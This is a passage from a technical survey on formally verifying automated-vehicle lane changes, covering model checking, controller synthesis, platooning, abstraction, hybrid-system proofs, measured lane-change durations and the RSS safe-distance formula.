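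Schwammberger verified with UPPAAL, in under four seconds, that no collision can occur. The progress property, that at least one car eventually changes lane, failed. In the counterexample, the two conflicting cars claim the empty lane, withdraw and claim again infinitely often without time passing, so the third car never gets to act. Schwammberger removed this stall by making each car hold its claim for a minimum time. The trigger-based games in the previous section had to exclude the same kind of stall.

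That still did not guarantee the stronger property that each car eventually changes lane. The property held for the third car, but the other two could block each other indefinitely. She therefore added a waiting state in which a car pauses for one to four time units after withdrawing. UPPAAL then confirmed the property for those two cars as well.

The pause probably works because UPPAAL runs the cars' actions one after another. The car that withdraws first leaves the lane clear for the other, and the pause keeps the first car from claiming it again too soon. If both cars withdrew at the same instant and paused for the same length of time, they would conflict again, just as A stays stuck in the two-car model when B copies its moves.

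The progress result is also much narrower than the safety theorem. Adding a fourth car raised the checking time from under 3 seconds to 1,025 seconds, and with a fifth car, the check did not finish within a day. The revised controller does not guarantee fairness either, since one car could get the lane far more often than the other.

### What no algorithm can decide

Linker and Hilscher (2015) proved in *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* that once the logic can measure lengths, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether some traffic situation satisfies it. A formula is always true exactly when no situation satisfies its negation, so no algorithm can decide for every formula whether it is always true either.

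Linker and Hilscher's proof represents a run of a two-counter machine as traffic along a motorway. A two-counter machine is a simple abstract computer, and no algorithm can always determine whether its program will stop. Each stretch of road of fixed length records one stage of the run, the number of reserved spaces between two markers gives the value of a counter, and the lane gives the machine's internal state. They then write a formula that some traffic situation satisfies exactly when the machine stops, so no algorithm can always determine whether a formula of the logic can be satisfied. The result holds even if formulas can measure only length and cannot count lanes.

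Despite the theorem, it is still possible to check one particular scenario, as Schwammberger did, because a fixed scenario with few cars has far less freedom than the construction, which needs an unlimited supply of cars. It is also still possible to prove general statements. Linker and Hilscher used the proof rules in the same paper to derive formally the lemma that a new reservation covers exactly the old claim.

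### Deriving the controller, and cars that act at once

Hilscher and colleagues designed their controllers by hand. *Synthesizing and Verifying Controllers for Multi-Lane Traffic Maneuvers* (Bochmann, Hilscher and colleagues, 2017) derives one systematically. The method prunes states backwards from the failures, which are states with overlapping reservations, much as the check of the two-car model in the previous section did. It also removes dead ends. What remains is the most permissive safe controller.

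They first tried a protocol without claims, in which a car reserves space in the next lane directly. Two cars drive level with each other on either side of an empty lane, and both try to move into it. If only one car can act at a time, the pruning produces a safe rule that a car may reserve space only if no other reservation overlaps it.

If both cars can act at the same instant, both can find the lane empty and reserve it. Since neither car controls the other, the method can prevent this only by forbidding both cars from ever reserving a lane. That makes lane changes impossible, so no suitable controller exists for this protocol.

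Adding the claim stage solves the problem, because the pruning then yields the rule that a car may reserve only if its claim overlaps no other claim or reservation. Two cars that claim the same space at once now see each other's claims, and neither reserves it. The 2011 proof had assumed that cars act one at a time, but Bochmann and colleagues showed that essentially the same controller is also safe when they act at the same time. The idea is much older than automated driving. Dekker's algorithm, from the 1960s, keeps two programs from using a shared resource at once by having each announce its claim first.

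Breaking the remaining deadlock requires a priority rule or randomness. The coin toss from the previous section works here too. If each car tosses a coin in every round to decide whether to claim, the conflict lasts two rounds on average.

Simultaneous action causes two more problems. First, a claim must stand long enough for every nearby car to notice it before it becomes a reservation, so the safety argument must account for message delay. Second, a fast car may come within braking distance of the gap just as another car reserves it. Bochmann and colleagues handle the second problem by requiring a safety margin at both ends of the claimed space. The margin depends on the largest difference in speed between cars and on how quickly a car can read the others' reservations.

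They also split each car's software into a velocity controller, a steering controller and a lane controller, and gave each a contract. For instance, the steering controller assumes that it will only be told to enter an adjacent lane, and the lane controller guarantees this. If the controllers' guarantees cover one another's assumptions, the whole system is safe. No controller guarantees the remaining assumption, that no car ahead is driving in the opposite direction, so the proof does not cover wrong-way drivers.

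The method also derived the messages between a lane-changing car and its helper. In this version, which is simpler than the 2011 protocol, the helper only sends its braking distance and the lane-changing car makes the decision.

None of this guarantees progress, because in heavy traffic the check may never succeed. The basic protocol also uses only gaps directly alongside the car, so the car never reaches a suitable gap that is a few metres ahead and moving at the same speed. In the two-car model, A and B would stay side by side forever, because the protocol regulates the lane change but not the change of speed needed first. Bochmann and colleagues suggest that a car could accelerate to the gap or negotiate with its neighbours to open one, but their model would need to represent time to cover either option.

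### Can these cars do it together?

When engineers plan a new function, they first need to know whether the cars have the abilities the manoeuvre requires. *Can we build it* (Damm, Peter and colleagues, 2013) proposes a method for answering this at the design stage. The method starts from a formal description of how the cars can move and communicate. It divides the verification into smaller problems and checks both that collisions are excluded and that the manoeuvre meets timed probabilistic requirements. One such requirement, from the two-car model, is "A reaches the right lane within 11 steps with probability at least 0.999", which the coin-tossing strategy meets. If the check fails, the engineers know before building anything that the planned abilities are insufficient.

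Cars from different makers raise a further problem, since no single team designs both halves of the joint strategy. Damm, Finkbeiner and Rakow (2016), in *What You Really Need To Know About Your Neighbor*, study how much the designers of one component need to know about the design of another. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Compatibility Checking for Autonomous Lane-Changing Assistance Systems*, check finished designs instead. They verified whether two vehicles in different lanes could exchange lanes under combinations of four lane-changing models. Some combinations were compatible and others were not. A model can satisfy all its own requirements and still fail with a particular partner. They propose using the results on the road to keep incompatible vehicles out of a section where lane changes take place.

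For example, suppose that in the two-car model one maker's cars always drive fast when abreast of another car, and a second maker's always drive slow. Two cars from different makers separate in the first step, but two from the same maker stay side by side forever. Each design is sensible on its own, but testing it only against cars that hold a steady speed would not reveal every failure.

### Joining and leaving a platoon

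In a platoon, the lead vehicle decides who goes first. A professional driver drives it, and the other vehicles follow at gaps of about 5 m. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verified how vehicles join and leave. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends the leader a request. The leader orders the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 m, and agrees to the request once the gap is open. The driver of the joining vehicle then changes lane by hand. Automatic speed control takes over once the vehicle is in the correct lane, and automatic steering follows when it is within 20 m of the vehicle ahead. Finally, the leader orders the gap closed.

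Kamali and colleagues wanted to verify the program that makes a vehicle's decisions, not just a model of it. The program represents the vehicle's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, so properties can refer to them. One property is that a vehicle never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. Another, a progress property, is that a vehicle eventually starts the lane change after it has asked to join and received agreement.

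The model checker for such programs, AJPF, is slow and has no notion of time, which led the team to divide the work:

| | AJPF | UPPAAL |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | the actual decision program of one vehicle | a simplified model of the leader and three other vehicles |
| Kind of property | beliefs, goals and actions | timing and coordination |
| Running time | about 12 hours | under 3 seconds |

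The AJPF check allows messages and sensor reports to arrive in any combination and without time limits. This over-approximates the real environment, so any property that holds for the program in the check also holds when messages arrive on a real schedule. In UPPAAL, the team checked that a vehicle receives agreement only after the gap has opened, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds in the model.

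The same code drove simulated vehicles and is meant for real ones, so this evidence is more relevant to real traffic than a proof about a simplified version of the software. It still has important gaps. The leader handles one request at a time, and Kamali and colleagues built the UPPAAL model by hand. They also left out the procedures for late messages and for dissolving the platoon when communication fails, because adding them made the program too large for AJPF to verify any property.

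### When some cars do not take part

The 2011 theorem assumes that every car runs the lane-change controller. If B has an ordinary driver, the induction fails at the step where a car enters new space, because nothing makes B check for overlap first. A can still avoid reserving space that B occupies, but B can steer into A's reservation. The safety proof then depends on assuming that the human driver will fulfil a duty to avoid this. *Safe Cooperation of Automated Vehicles* (2017) notes that a well-known proof for automated cruise control likewise assumed that all vehicles cooperate and communicate and that no unexpected vehicle appears.

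Cars on sale in 2025 and 2026 do not appear to satisfy this premise. *Beyond the Proving Ground* (2026) covers independent tests of commercially available assisted lane-change systems on public roads with lidar, a laser-based range sensor. These systems generally use the car's own sensors to find a gap and signal the move with the indicator, without negotiating by radio. Cooperative lane changes have reached field experiments, but the one cited in the same paper has "proof-of-concept" in its title.

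Unreliable radio is one obstacle to cooperative lane changes. *A CAV Cooperative Lane Change Protocol With CTH Safety Guarantee* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard for mobile networks with field measurements. For fully automated cooperative lane changes, the standard allows at most 0.01% message loss and 10 ms of delay. In one test, two cars 85 to 95 m apart on a straight, open road lost more than 10% of messages despite a clear line of sight. With the line of sight blocked, as can happen when a large vehicle cuts in between, all messages failed at some distances below 100 m. A test on urban roads found losses above 4% within 150 m, and in a truck platoon on an open highway the signal was sometimes weaker than the noise.

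Fan and colleagues therefore designed a protocol that remains safe whatever messages are lost. A car that needs more room asks the car behind the gap to slow down. Every stage that depends on an answer has a time limit, after which a car that has heard nothing returns to normal driving. The safety rule, a constant time headway, requires a follower's distance to the car ahead to be at least its speed multiplied by a fixed time Δ\*. They prove that cars in the target lane always satisfy this rule and that the system resets within a bounded time, even if every message is lost. They do not guarantee a lane change, because a car with too little room behind it stays in its lane if no request gets through. In simulations with poor radio conditions, lane changes succeeded at least 5.3% more often than under the alternative protocols.

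This protocol does not assume reliable radio, but it still assumes that every car takes part. It is for highways reserved for connected automated cars, all of which start at the same speed. The proof also requires Δ\* to be longer than a lane change takes. If lane changes take about three seconds, cars at 30 m/s would have to stay more than 90 m apart, and a lane would carry fewer than 1,200 cars an hour.

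## When a result about the model holds on the road

Fan and colleagues' protocol stays safe whatever messages go missing, but this is a theorem about modelled cars. To apply it to real cars, an engineer needs a further argument that leads from "verified in the model" to "holds on the road". This transfer argument has five premises:

1. The model's moves match what cars can physically do.
2. Nothing that matters happens between steps, a premise that the next section tests together with reaction time and safe distance.
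3. The other drivers stay within the model, which is the subject of "Modelling the other driver".
4. The car knows the state it is in, which "Driving on imperfect sensing" examines.
5. The software does what the verified strategy says, which "More cars and real planning software" takes up.

If a premise fails, the proof no longer shows that the cars are safe, though they may be. The one-step lane swap in the first section did not satisfy the second premise. The rest of this section tests the first premise.

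### Abstraction and over-approximation

An abstraction groups the states of a detailed system into fewer, coarser ones. For the two-car model, we can group real leads by whole car lengths of 5 m. Lead 1 stands for any real lead from 5 m to just under 10 m, lead 2 for 10 m to just under 15 m, and lead 3 for 15 m or more. The negative leads mirror these. Lead 0 covers any lead under 5 m in either direction, where the two cars overlap lengthwise.

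A model is an over-approximation if it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. More exactly, whenever the real cars can get from one situation to another, the model must have a step between the groups containing those situations.

If the model over-approximates real traffic, any safety property that holds in the model also holds on the road. Suppose two real cars could collide. Replacing each situation up to and including the collision with its group would give a run of the model that also ends in a collision. So if a model checker searches all the model's runs and finds no collision, the real cars cannot collide either. The same reasoning applies to any property that is true of every run, such as a lane change being inevitable.

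A collision in the model does not prove that the strategy can cause one on the road, because it may depend on a move that no real car can make. Engineers call such a collision a spurious counterexample, and they have to check each counterexample against the real system before they conclude that the strategy is unsafe.

The two-car model is not an over-approximation, even for cars that drive at exactly 25 or 30 m/s. Suppose A starts 2 m behind B in the next lane, which the model counts as abreast. A drives at 30 m/s for one second while B drives at 25 m/s, so A ends up 3 m ahead and still overlaps B. The model's only step here is to lead 1, where A may change lanes, but on the road that lane change would steer A into B's side.

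We can fix this by letting the step from lead 0 end at either 0 or 1, with neither car able to choose which. A must then check its lead before moving over. If B stays slow, A is clear within two seconds.

Adding steps can also allow runs that real cars could not produce. Suppose each car can hold its speed only to within 0.25 m/s. When both cars drive fast, A's lead can shrink by up to 0.5 m each second, so a lead of 5.2 m can become 4.7 m. The model therefore needs a step from lead 1 to lead 0 and, for the same reason, steps from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1. B can then catch A from lead 3 in three steps, although real cars would need more than 20 seconds. The rule "drive fast when ahead" no longer guarantees anything in this model. Cells of 0.5 m would bring the model's catch-up time close to the real one, but they would multiply the number of states by about nine.

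### When the claim is about a strategy

A guarantee is harder to transfer from the model to the road. If the model gives car A too many moves, A's strategy may use one that A lacks on the road. If the model gives car B too few, A's strategy may fail against a move that the model left out. An over-approximation may add moves for both cars, so it does not support a guarantee by itself.

The condition that does is called alternating simulation. It dates from 1998, when Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, generalised the older idea of simulation to systems with several players. For car A, the condition pairs model states with real states that have the same labels, and it must hold for every pair:

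- For every move that A has in the model, A has a matching real move.
- Whatever B really does against that real move, B has a model move that leads to another matched pair.

If the starting states form such a pair, any ATL formula about what A can guarantee is true on the road whenever it is true in the model.

A small example from Alur and colleagues shows why comparing runs is not enough. Two processes each control one variable. Both variables start as false, and each process may leave its own unchanged or set it permanently to true. In a variant of the system, the second process decides both variables while both are false. The two systems have exactly the same runs, because any combination of values can follow the start in either. But the first process can ensure its variable is true after one step in the original, and it cannot in the variant. Two traffic models could likewise allow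 the same courses of events and still differ in what A can guarantee.

The conditions for carrying a verdict over depend on the kind of claim:

| Verdict in the model | What the model must satisfy for the verdict to hold on the road |
|---|---|
| Every run is free of collisions | It allows every run that real cars can drive |
| Some run reaches the goal (a plan) | It contains that run only if real cars can drive it |
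| A has a strategy that secures the goal | A has no move that it lacks in reality, and B has every move that it has in reality |
| A has no such strategy | A has every move that it has in reality, and B has no move that it lacks in reality |

The last two rows place opposite requirements on the model, so a simplified model can rarely support both a "yes" and a "no". An engineer who wants both needs one model that is pessimistic about A's chances and another that is optimistic.

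A program can check alternating simulation between two finite systems in polynomial time. A real road is not a finite system, so although engineers can automate the check against a more detailed finite model, they have to use physics to justify the step from that model to the road.

### The two-car model fails in both directions

The model overstates how quickly A can maneuver. A changes lane in one second instead of about three, and its speed jumps instantly from 25 to 30 m/s, which would take a real car 2.5 seconds at an acceleration of 2 m/s².

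The model is also too strict with B, which can never drive below 25 m/s, or 90 km/h. Real drivers brake.

The braking limit produces a false "yes". One of A's three rules for excluding collisions under the duty assumption is to drive slow when behind. Suppose A follows B in the same lane, both at 25 m/s, with a lead of −3 that corresponds to exactly 15 m, leaving 10 m of clear road between them. B now brakes at 8 m/s², while A follows its rule by holding 25 m/s. The gap shrinks by 4t² metres after t seconds, so A hits B after about 1.6 seconds. B has not broken the duty assumption, because it never changed lane.

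The model can also give a false "no". It finds that A cannot rule out a collision if it starts abreast of a B that is free to steer into it, but it does not allow A to brake hard. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the cars 1.8 m wide, there is 1.7 m between them. At the normal pace of three seconds for a lane change, B needs about 1.5 seconds to cross that gap. By braking at 8 m/s², A drops back a full car length in 1.1 seconds, so it escapes if it starts braking within about 0.4 seconds. The model's "no" is therefore wrong when B moves over at that pace. If B swerves harder, whether A can escape depends on figures that the model does not include.

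One of the model's negative results also holds on the road. No deterministic strategy can guarantee A the right lane, because B can copy every move A makes. This proof uses no speeds or distances and assumes only that B can do whatever A can. It therefore applies to real driving when two identical cars start level, even with braking and slow lane changes. The model's result alone would not justify that conclusion.

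Of the model's two flaws, not letting B brake to a standstill is the more serious. If we make a lane change last three steps, during which A occupies both lanes, the coin-tossing strategy still works, because A drives fast throughout to stay ahead or slow throughout to stay behind. A's average time to reach the right lane rises only from 3 steps to 5. But if we let B brake to a standstill, the strategy no longer guarantees safety. A can restore the guarantee only by keeping a gap larger than 15 m, the maximum lead in the model.

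### Linking the lane model to equations of motion

Hilscher and colleagues' lane-change proof avoids this problem because it works for reservations of any length and leaves the physics to an assumption.

Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski, in *Linking Spatial and Dynamic Models for Traffic Maneuvers* (2015), supply the physics. They describe a car's speed v by

(Mr² + J) · dv/dt = −C r² v² + r T

where M is the car's mass, r the radius of its wheels, J their combined moment of inertia, C the drag coefficient and T the torque from engine or brakes. If the brakes can always achieve a deceleration u, the car stops within v²/(2u).

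They then replace each formula that the lane-change controller evaluates with a comparison of sensor readings:

| What the protocol checks | What the car compares |
|---|---|
| My reservation overlaps no other | My braking distance is shorter than the distance to the car ahead |
| My claim overlaps no reservation | My braking distance is shorter than the distance to the next car ahead in the target lane, and the longest braking distance of any car is shorter than the distance to the next car behind there |
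| My claim overlaps no other claim | No car on the far side of the target lane is indicating towards it |

A car doesn't need to look behind in its own lane, because the car behind makes the same forward check. Every comparison in the physical controller is at least as strict as the formula it replaces, so the controller makes only moves that the abstract protocol allows, and the safety proof still applies.

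This strictness prevents some lane changes. A car can't measure the braking distance of the car behind the gap, so it has to assume the longest braking distance of any car on the road. If the worst case is a car driving at 130 km/h and braking at 6 m/s², the space behind must be at least 109 m, even if the actual car is driving slowly.

The result holds on the road only if every car runs the controller or has a driver who follows the same rules by hand. Olderog and colleagues want a smart car to be able to drive among ordinary ones, and their sensors need no radio, but the theorem does not cover a driver who ignores the rules. The sensors must provide the car's own speed, the distances to the car ahead and to the cars ahead and behind in both neighbouring lanes, and the indicators of cars two lanes away.

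The car also needs room to change lanes. Olderog and colleagues model the lane change as steering one way and then the other at constant speed, which takes a time t that depends on the speed. They assume that the distance to the cars ahead in both the old and new lanes exceeds the car's maximum braking distance plus the distance it covers in time t. At 25 m/s, with brakes that achieve 8 m/s² and a three-second lane change, that is 39 + 75 = 114 m. The comparisons in the table include only the braking distance, so an engineer would have to add the other 75 m to the safety margin.

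The result for the distance controller is also slightly weaker than the proof about lanes requires. It shows that a car that starts far enough back never touches the car ahead, whereas the proof assumes that the reserved spaces never overlap. Connecting the two would take a further argument about how far a car may cut into its braking distance while it corrects its speed.

Olderog and colleagues think many real projects fail at this kind of link because software engineers and control engineers come from different traditions and do not negotiate the interface explicitly.

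### Proving safety directly on continuous motion

Researchers can also skip the coarse model and work with a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, as Hamarneh's hybrid games do. Safety is undecidable for hybrid systems too, so researchers either guide a proof by hand or compute approximations.

Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, chose the guided proof. Their cars obey simple equations: position changes at the rate of the speed, and speed at the rate of the acceleration. All cars can brake at least at a rate b and at most at a rate B. The central condition is that a follower f is safely behind a leader l when

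x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

where x is position and v speed. In words, f must be able to stop behind l even if l brakes as hard as any car can and f only as hard as every car can. If both drive at 25 m/s, with b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², f needs at least 13 m of clear road. In the example above, A had 10 m.

The controller may always brake, and it may choose any acceleration within the car's limits as long as the condition will still hold when the controller can next react. The proof allows for a reaction delay. Because the proof covers every permitted choice, it applies to a whole family of controllers. A carmaker could substitute its own controller and would then have to redo only the two-car part of the proof.

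Loos and colleagues first proved the two-car case with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. They then extended the proof to a lane with any number of cars, using the fact that a car safely behind its leader is also safely behind its leader's leader. They modeled a lane change as a car entering one lane and leaving another. A car may enter a lane only if it is safely behind the car ahead and the car behind is safely behind it. It may be in both lanes for any length of time, so the proof holds however long the lane change takes. The two-car model could use the same over-approximation instead of a guess about duration.

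The condition on entry also prevents a conflict that a local check would miss. If two cars move into a lane at the same time, one ahead of a third car and one behind it, and each requests room, the third car may receive one request to slow down and another to speed up. Under the entry condition, no car has to make room, because the space must already exist.

The theorem covers any number of cars and lanes, but people had to find the right condition and give the prover an intermediate formula to complete the proof. The model's cars have no steering, its lanes are straight, and a chosen acceleration takes effect at once. Loos and colleagues left curved lanes and inaccurate sensors to future work. The theorem also assumes that every car follows the control rules, and it doesn't guarantee that a car can ever change lanes.

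Li, Braught and colleagues (2026), in *Verse*, automate the work instead. An engineer writes each car's decision rules in Python, and the tool combines them with a map and a model of the sensors to form a scenario. It then translates the scenario into a hybrid automaton. This consists of a finite set of driving modes, such as "follow lane" or "switch left", with equations of motion for each mode and rules for moving between modes. Li and colleagues prove that the automaton has exactly the same runs as the scenario.

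Verse then computes which positions and speeds the cars can reach. It starts from a set of initial states, encloses the reachable states in slightly larger boxes (an over-approximation), and repeats this for every mode the cars enter. If no box touches an unsafe state, the scenario is safe.

The cars in Verse can steer, but only within physical limits. In a lane-change test with three lanes, the manoeuvre requires a steering angle of 0.73 radians, but the car's wheels can turn only 0.61, so the limit applies during every lane change. Verse checked the two-car version in under 6 seconds, visiting 5 combinations of modes. JuliaReach, which needs the whole automaton written out in advance, had to handle 11,025 combinations and took four minutes. However, the steering formula implies a speed of about 1.5 m/s, so the test evaluates the tool but provides little evidence about motorway driving.

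The road's shape also matters. Li and colleagues ran three cars with the same decision rules on straight lanes and found no violation. When they changed one line to put the cars on a curved road, they found that the cars could come too close after a lane change. A model made of straight cells cannot represent that difference.

The boxes give looser bounds as cars are added. In a line of braking vehicles, the true minimum spacing was between 11.5 and 12.9 m. Verse could certify 11.1 m for two vehicles, 7.7 m for three and 4.3 m for four, because uncertainty about each vehicle carries over to the one behind it. If the bound kept falling at that rate, it would drop below the required 1 m with a fifth vehicle, and Verse would report a possible violation where none exists. JuliaReach certified about 11.9 m in every case, but took 21 to 42 times as long.

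A result from Verse also applies only to the starting positions and time span the engineer specifies. The introductory example covers 20 seconds and lets the first car start anywhere in a box 0.1 m long and 1.6 m wide. The other vehicles often just follow their lane at constant speed, so the check combines a detailed model of the car with a very restricted model of other drivers. Verse can't yet represent a cruise control that continuously adjusts to the car ahead, because its vehicles affect one another only when they switch modes.

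### A discrete model of curved motion

In *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicle Models*, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues keep a model with fixed steps and add a margin to make it an over-approximation. A planner gives the vehicle a path made of straight segments. The real vehicle cannot follow the corners exactly, but for many controllers engineers can prove a limit on how far it strays from the path. If the planned path stays further than that limit from every obstacle, the real vehicle will not hit any of them, and the checker no longer needs the equations of motion.

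Under a second theorem, the checker has to test only regular moments, spaced at most L/V apart, where L is the combined straying distance of the vehicle and the obstacle and V is the obstacle's top speed.

This condition is hard to meet on a motorway. The margin L must be less than about 3.5 m, the distance to a car in the next lane, or the checker would treat ordinary overtaking as a collision. With V = 30 m/s, the steps must then be shorter than about 0.12 seconds. The two-car model's one-second steps would require a margin of 30 m.

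The proof of this second theorem also has a gap. It assumes that an obstacle that comes within L of the path between two checks must cross the path, but the obstacle can instead pass just outside a corner. With L = 1 m and a right-angled corner, an obstacle that passes 0.9 m away can be 1.03 m away at the checks before and after. The shortfall is at most about 13%, and it is much smaller for the shallow bends of a lane change, so a slightly larger margin would repair the theorem.

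Gu and colleagues used the method to test a collision-avoidance algorithm that treats moving objects rather like magnets that repel each other. They connected the algorithm's code to the model checker UPPAAL STRATEGO without modelling how it works. At first, the algorithm failed in every scenario. In one counterexample, it pulled the vehicle towards a slower obstacle, and in another, a vehicle facing an oncoming obstacle kept retreating until it reached the edge of the map, where the obstacle hit it. After two corrections, the algorithm passed all the scenarios with one obstacle, but with two obstacles the checker found a new collision in under 8 seconds.

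Those passes also depend on excluding obstacles that appear too close to avoid. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the result rests on an assumption about where other road users can come from.

### What each method gains and costs

| | How it treats motion | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olderog and colleagues | Sensor comparisons connect the lane protocol to equations of motion | The proof about lanes stays simple and covers any number of cars | Worst-case distances prevent many lane changes; every driver must follow the rules |
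| Loos and colleagues | Continuous speed and position on straight lanes | Any number of cars and lanes; a lane change may take any length of time | People must guide the proof; no steering; every car must follow the rules |
| Li and colleagues | Boxes around all reachable positions, with steering and curved roads | Automatic, and works on decision rules written in Python | Limited time and starting positions; less precise with each added car |
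| Gu and colleagues | Regular checks of a planned path with a margin around it | Automatic, gives counterexamples and accepts existing code | Very short steps at motorway speed; tested with two obstacles at most |

All four methods fix a controller, or limits on what it may choose, and check every run that can follow. Because none of them searches for a strategy, they need only an ordinary over-approximation, which is easier to justify than alternating simulation.

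The same shortcut works for the two-car model. An engineer can search it for a promising strategy, fix that strategy, and then check it in a second model where A's moves take as long as they do in reality and B can make any move a real car can. The result then depends only on the second model, whatever was wrong with the first. The three rules for A would fail this check because B can brake, and the engineer would have to replace "drive slow when behind" with a rule that depends on the gap.

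## Time steps, reaction time and safe distance

The second premise of the transfer argument is that nothing important happens between the model's time steps. A related assumption is that a car can react instantly to another car's actions. Both can change the two-car model's verification results.

### What can happen inside a step

Under the first section's definition, the cars collide only if they end a step in the same cell. If A and B start abreast and slow, with A on the left, A can avoid B forever, whatever B does. A changes speed at every step while the cars are abreast, drives fast once it is ahead, and drives slow once it is behind.

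The strategy works because, from this starting state, the cars always have the same speed while they are side by side, and a car must hold its speed when it changes lanes. If B steers into A's lane while A changes speed, B ends the step one cell ahead of A or one cell behind. If B also changes speed, the cars stay side by side in different lanes and A changes speed again. Once the cars are one cell apart, A's speed keeps B from closing the gap. So the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬collision is true.

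The formula is false under the corrected rule because B can steer into A in the first step. The two cases differ only in how they define a collision.

The second verdict is closer to the truth. If A jumps to 30 m/s while B crosses at 25 m/s, A is only 2.5 m ahead after half a second, when B is straddling the lane marking. Each car is 5 m long, so they still overlap by 2.5 m.

A shorter step reduces this kind of error but makes the search much larger. With steps of 0.1 s, cars whose speeds differ by 5 m/s move only 0.5 m relative to each other between checks, so a test of the cars' outlines can miss at most a brief contact at a corner. An industrial model described in "More cars and real planning software" uses the one-second step. Modellers can also forbid the dangerous pairs of moves, as the corrected rule does and as a 2026 highway game does for simultaneous swaps (see "Modelling the other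 driver").

### How long a lane change takes

A lane change in the two-car model takes one second. *Exploration of lane-changing duration for heavy vehicles and passenger cars* (Li, Li and Ni, 2021) measures 7,674 real lane changes by cars and 746 by heavy vehicles, using highD, a collection of vehicle paths that drones recorded above German motorways near Cologne in 2017 and 2018. The cars took 5.7 s on average and the heavy vehicles 6.2 s. The shortest lane change by a car took 2.95 s, so the three seconds used in earlier sections are close to the minimum in these data.

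The measured duration of a lane change depends on how its start and end are defined. Li, Yang and Pan (2021), in *In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway*, used part of the same collection and timed the whole sideways movement. The average was 7.6 s for cars moving left and 7.8 s for cars moving right, with a minimum of 3.56 s. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) calls it somewhat arbitrary to identify the start and end from the curvature of a car's path, and measures a lower bound on the duration instead. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports an average of 4.3 s for highways in American data. All of these averages are well above one second, although many older traffic simulators treated a lane change as instantaneous.

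Longer lane changes make some earlier results worse. If a lane change takes six steps, the coin-tossing strategy needs 8 steps on average to get A into the right lane, instead of 3. The protocol by Fan and colleagues, which tolerates any loss of messages, requires a time gap longer than a lane change. If a lane change takes 5.7 s, cars travelling at 30 m/s would have to stay more than 171 m apart, and a lane would carry only about 630 cars an hour.

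A slow lane change also gives the other car time to react. The previous section showed that if B steers into A over three seconds, A escapes only if it starts braking within about 0.4 s. If B takes 5.7 s to change lanes, it reaches A's side after about 2.8 s. A needs 1.1 s of hard braking to drop back a car length, so it has about 1.7 s to notice and respond.

With a response time of one second, A escapes whenever B's lane change lasts more than about 4.2 s. More than three quarters of the car lane changes that Li, Li and Ni measured took that long. But their data include only successful lane changes, and a driver who swerves without looking may be much quicker.

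### Reacting one step late

Because both cars choose their moves at the same moment, any rule that responds to B responds one step late.

Suppose A follows B in the same lane, one cell behind, with both cars fast, and A's rule is to match B's speed. B now slows down, but A stays fast because it has not yet detected the change. A's lead over B becomes −1 + 6 − 5 = 0, so the cars collide before A can respond. If A starts two cells behind, its lead goes from −2 to −1 in the first step, then stays at −1 because A slows in the second step.

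A lead of two cells, or 10 m, is therefore enough. Since the cars are 5 m long, this leaves 5 m of clear road. Each further step of delay adds one cell to the required lead. If A could see B's move before choosing its own, a lead of one cell would be enough.

The rule "drive slow when behind" needs no reaction time at all, because A does not wait to see what B does. The coin-tossing strategy does depend on fresh information. Suppose A sees each state one step late, and the cars start abreast and slow in different lanes:

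1. A's coin tells it to drive fast, and B stays slow. The lead is now 1.
2. A still sees a lead of 0 and tosses again. This time it slows down, while B speeds up. The lead is back to 0.
3. A now sees the lead of 1 from the first step and moves over. It is steering into B's side.

B has respected the duty assumption throughout. A can repair its strategy by moving to the right lane only when it has driven fast since the moment the reported lead was positive, or slow since the moment it was negative. Then the true lead cannot be 0. A still reaches the right lane with probability 1, though it may have to wait longer.

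### The safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Real cars can stop, so they need far more room than 10 m. The best-known calculation of safe distance comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

No car can rule out every collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if its neighbours steer into it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore aims for a weaker guarantee, that the car never causes a collision. It turns the legal "duty of care" into formulas for situations including rear-end collisions, cutting in and areas with limited visibility (see "Driving on imperfect sensing").

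For rear-end collisions, RSS starts from the same worst case as Loos and colleagues, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as any car is assumed to and the follower only as hard as every car can. Before it brakes, the follower takes a response time ρ, during which it might even be accelerating. The clear road between the two cars must be at least

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

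where v_r is the follower's speed, v_f the speed of the car ahead, a_accel the follower's highest acceleration, a_min the braking that the follower is sure to achieve and a_max the hardest braking of the car ahead. If the result is negative, d is zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s, the response time is 1 s, the follower may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at no less than 4 m/s², and the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The terms are then:

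| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | The follower drives on for 1 s | 25 m |
| ½ a_accel ρ² | It speeds up to 27 m/s in that second | 1 m |
| (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) | It brakes from 27 m/s to a standstill | 91 m |
| − v_f² / (2 a_max) | The car ahead also moves on while it brakes | −39 m |
| d | | 78 m |

The formula compares only the positions where the cars stop. This is enough because the follower brakes less hard than the car ahead. If the car ahead is faster at first, the gap grows until the speeds are equal. From then on, the follower is faster until both cars stop, so the gap shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

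The response time accounts for half of the 78 m, since the result would be 39 m with ρ = 0. The added 39 m consists of 26 m that the follower covers before it brakes and 13 m that it needs because it then brakes from a higher speed.

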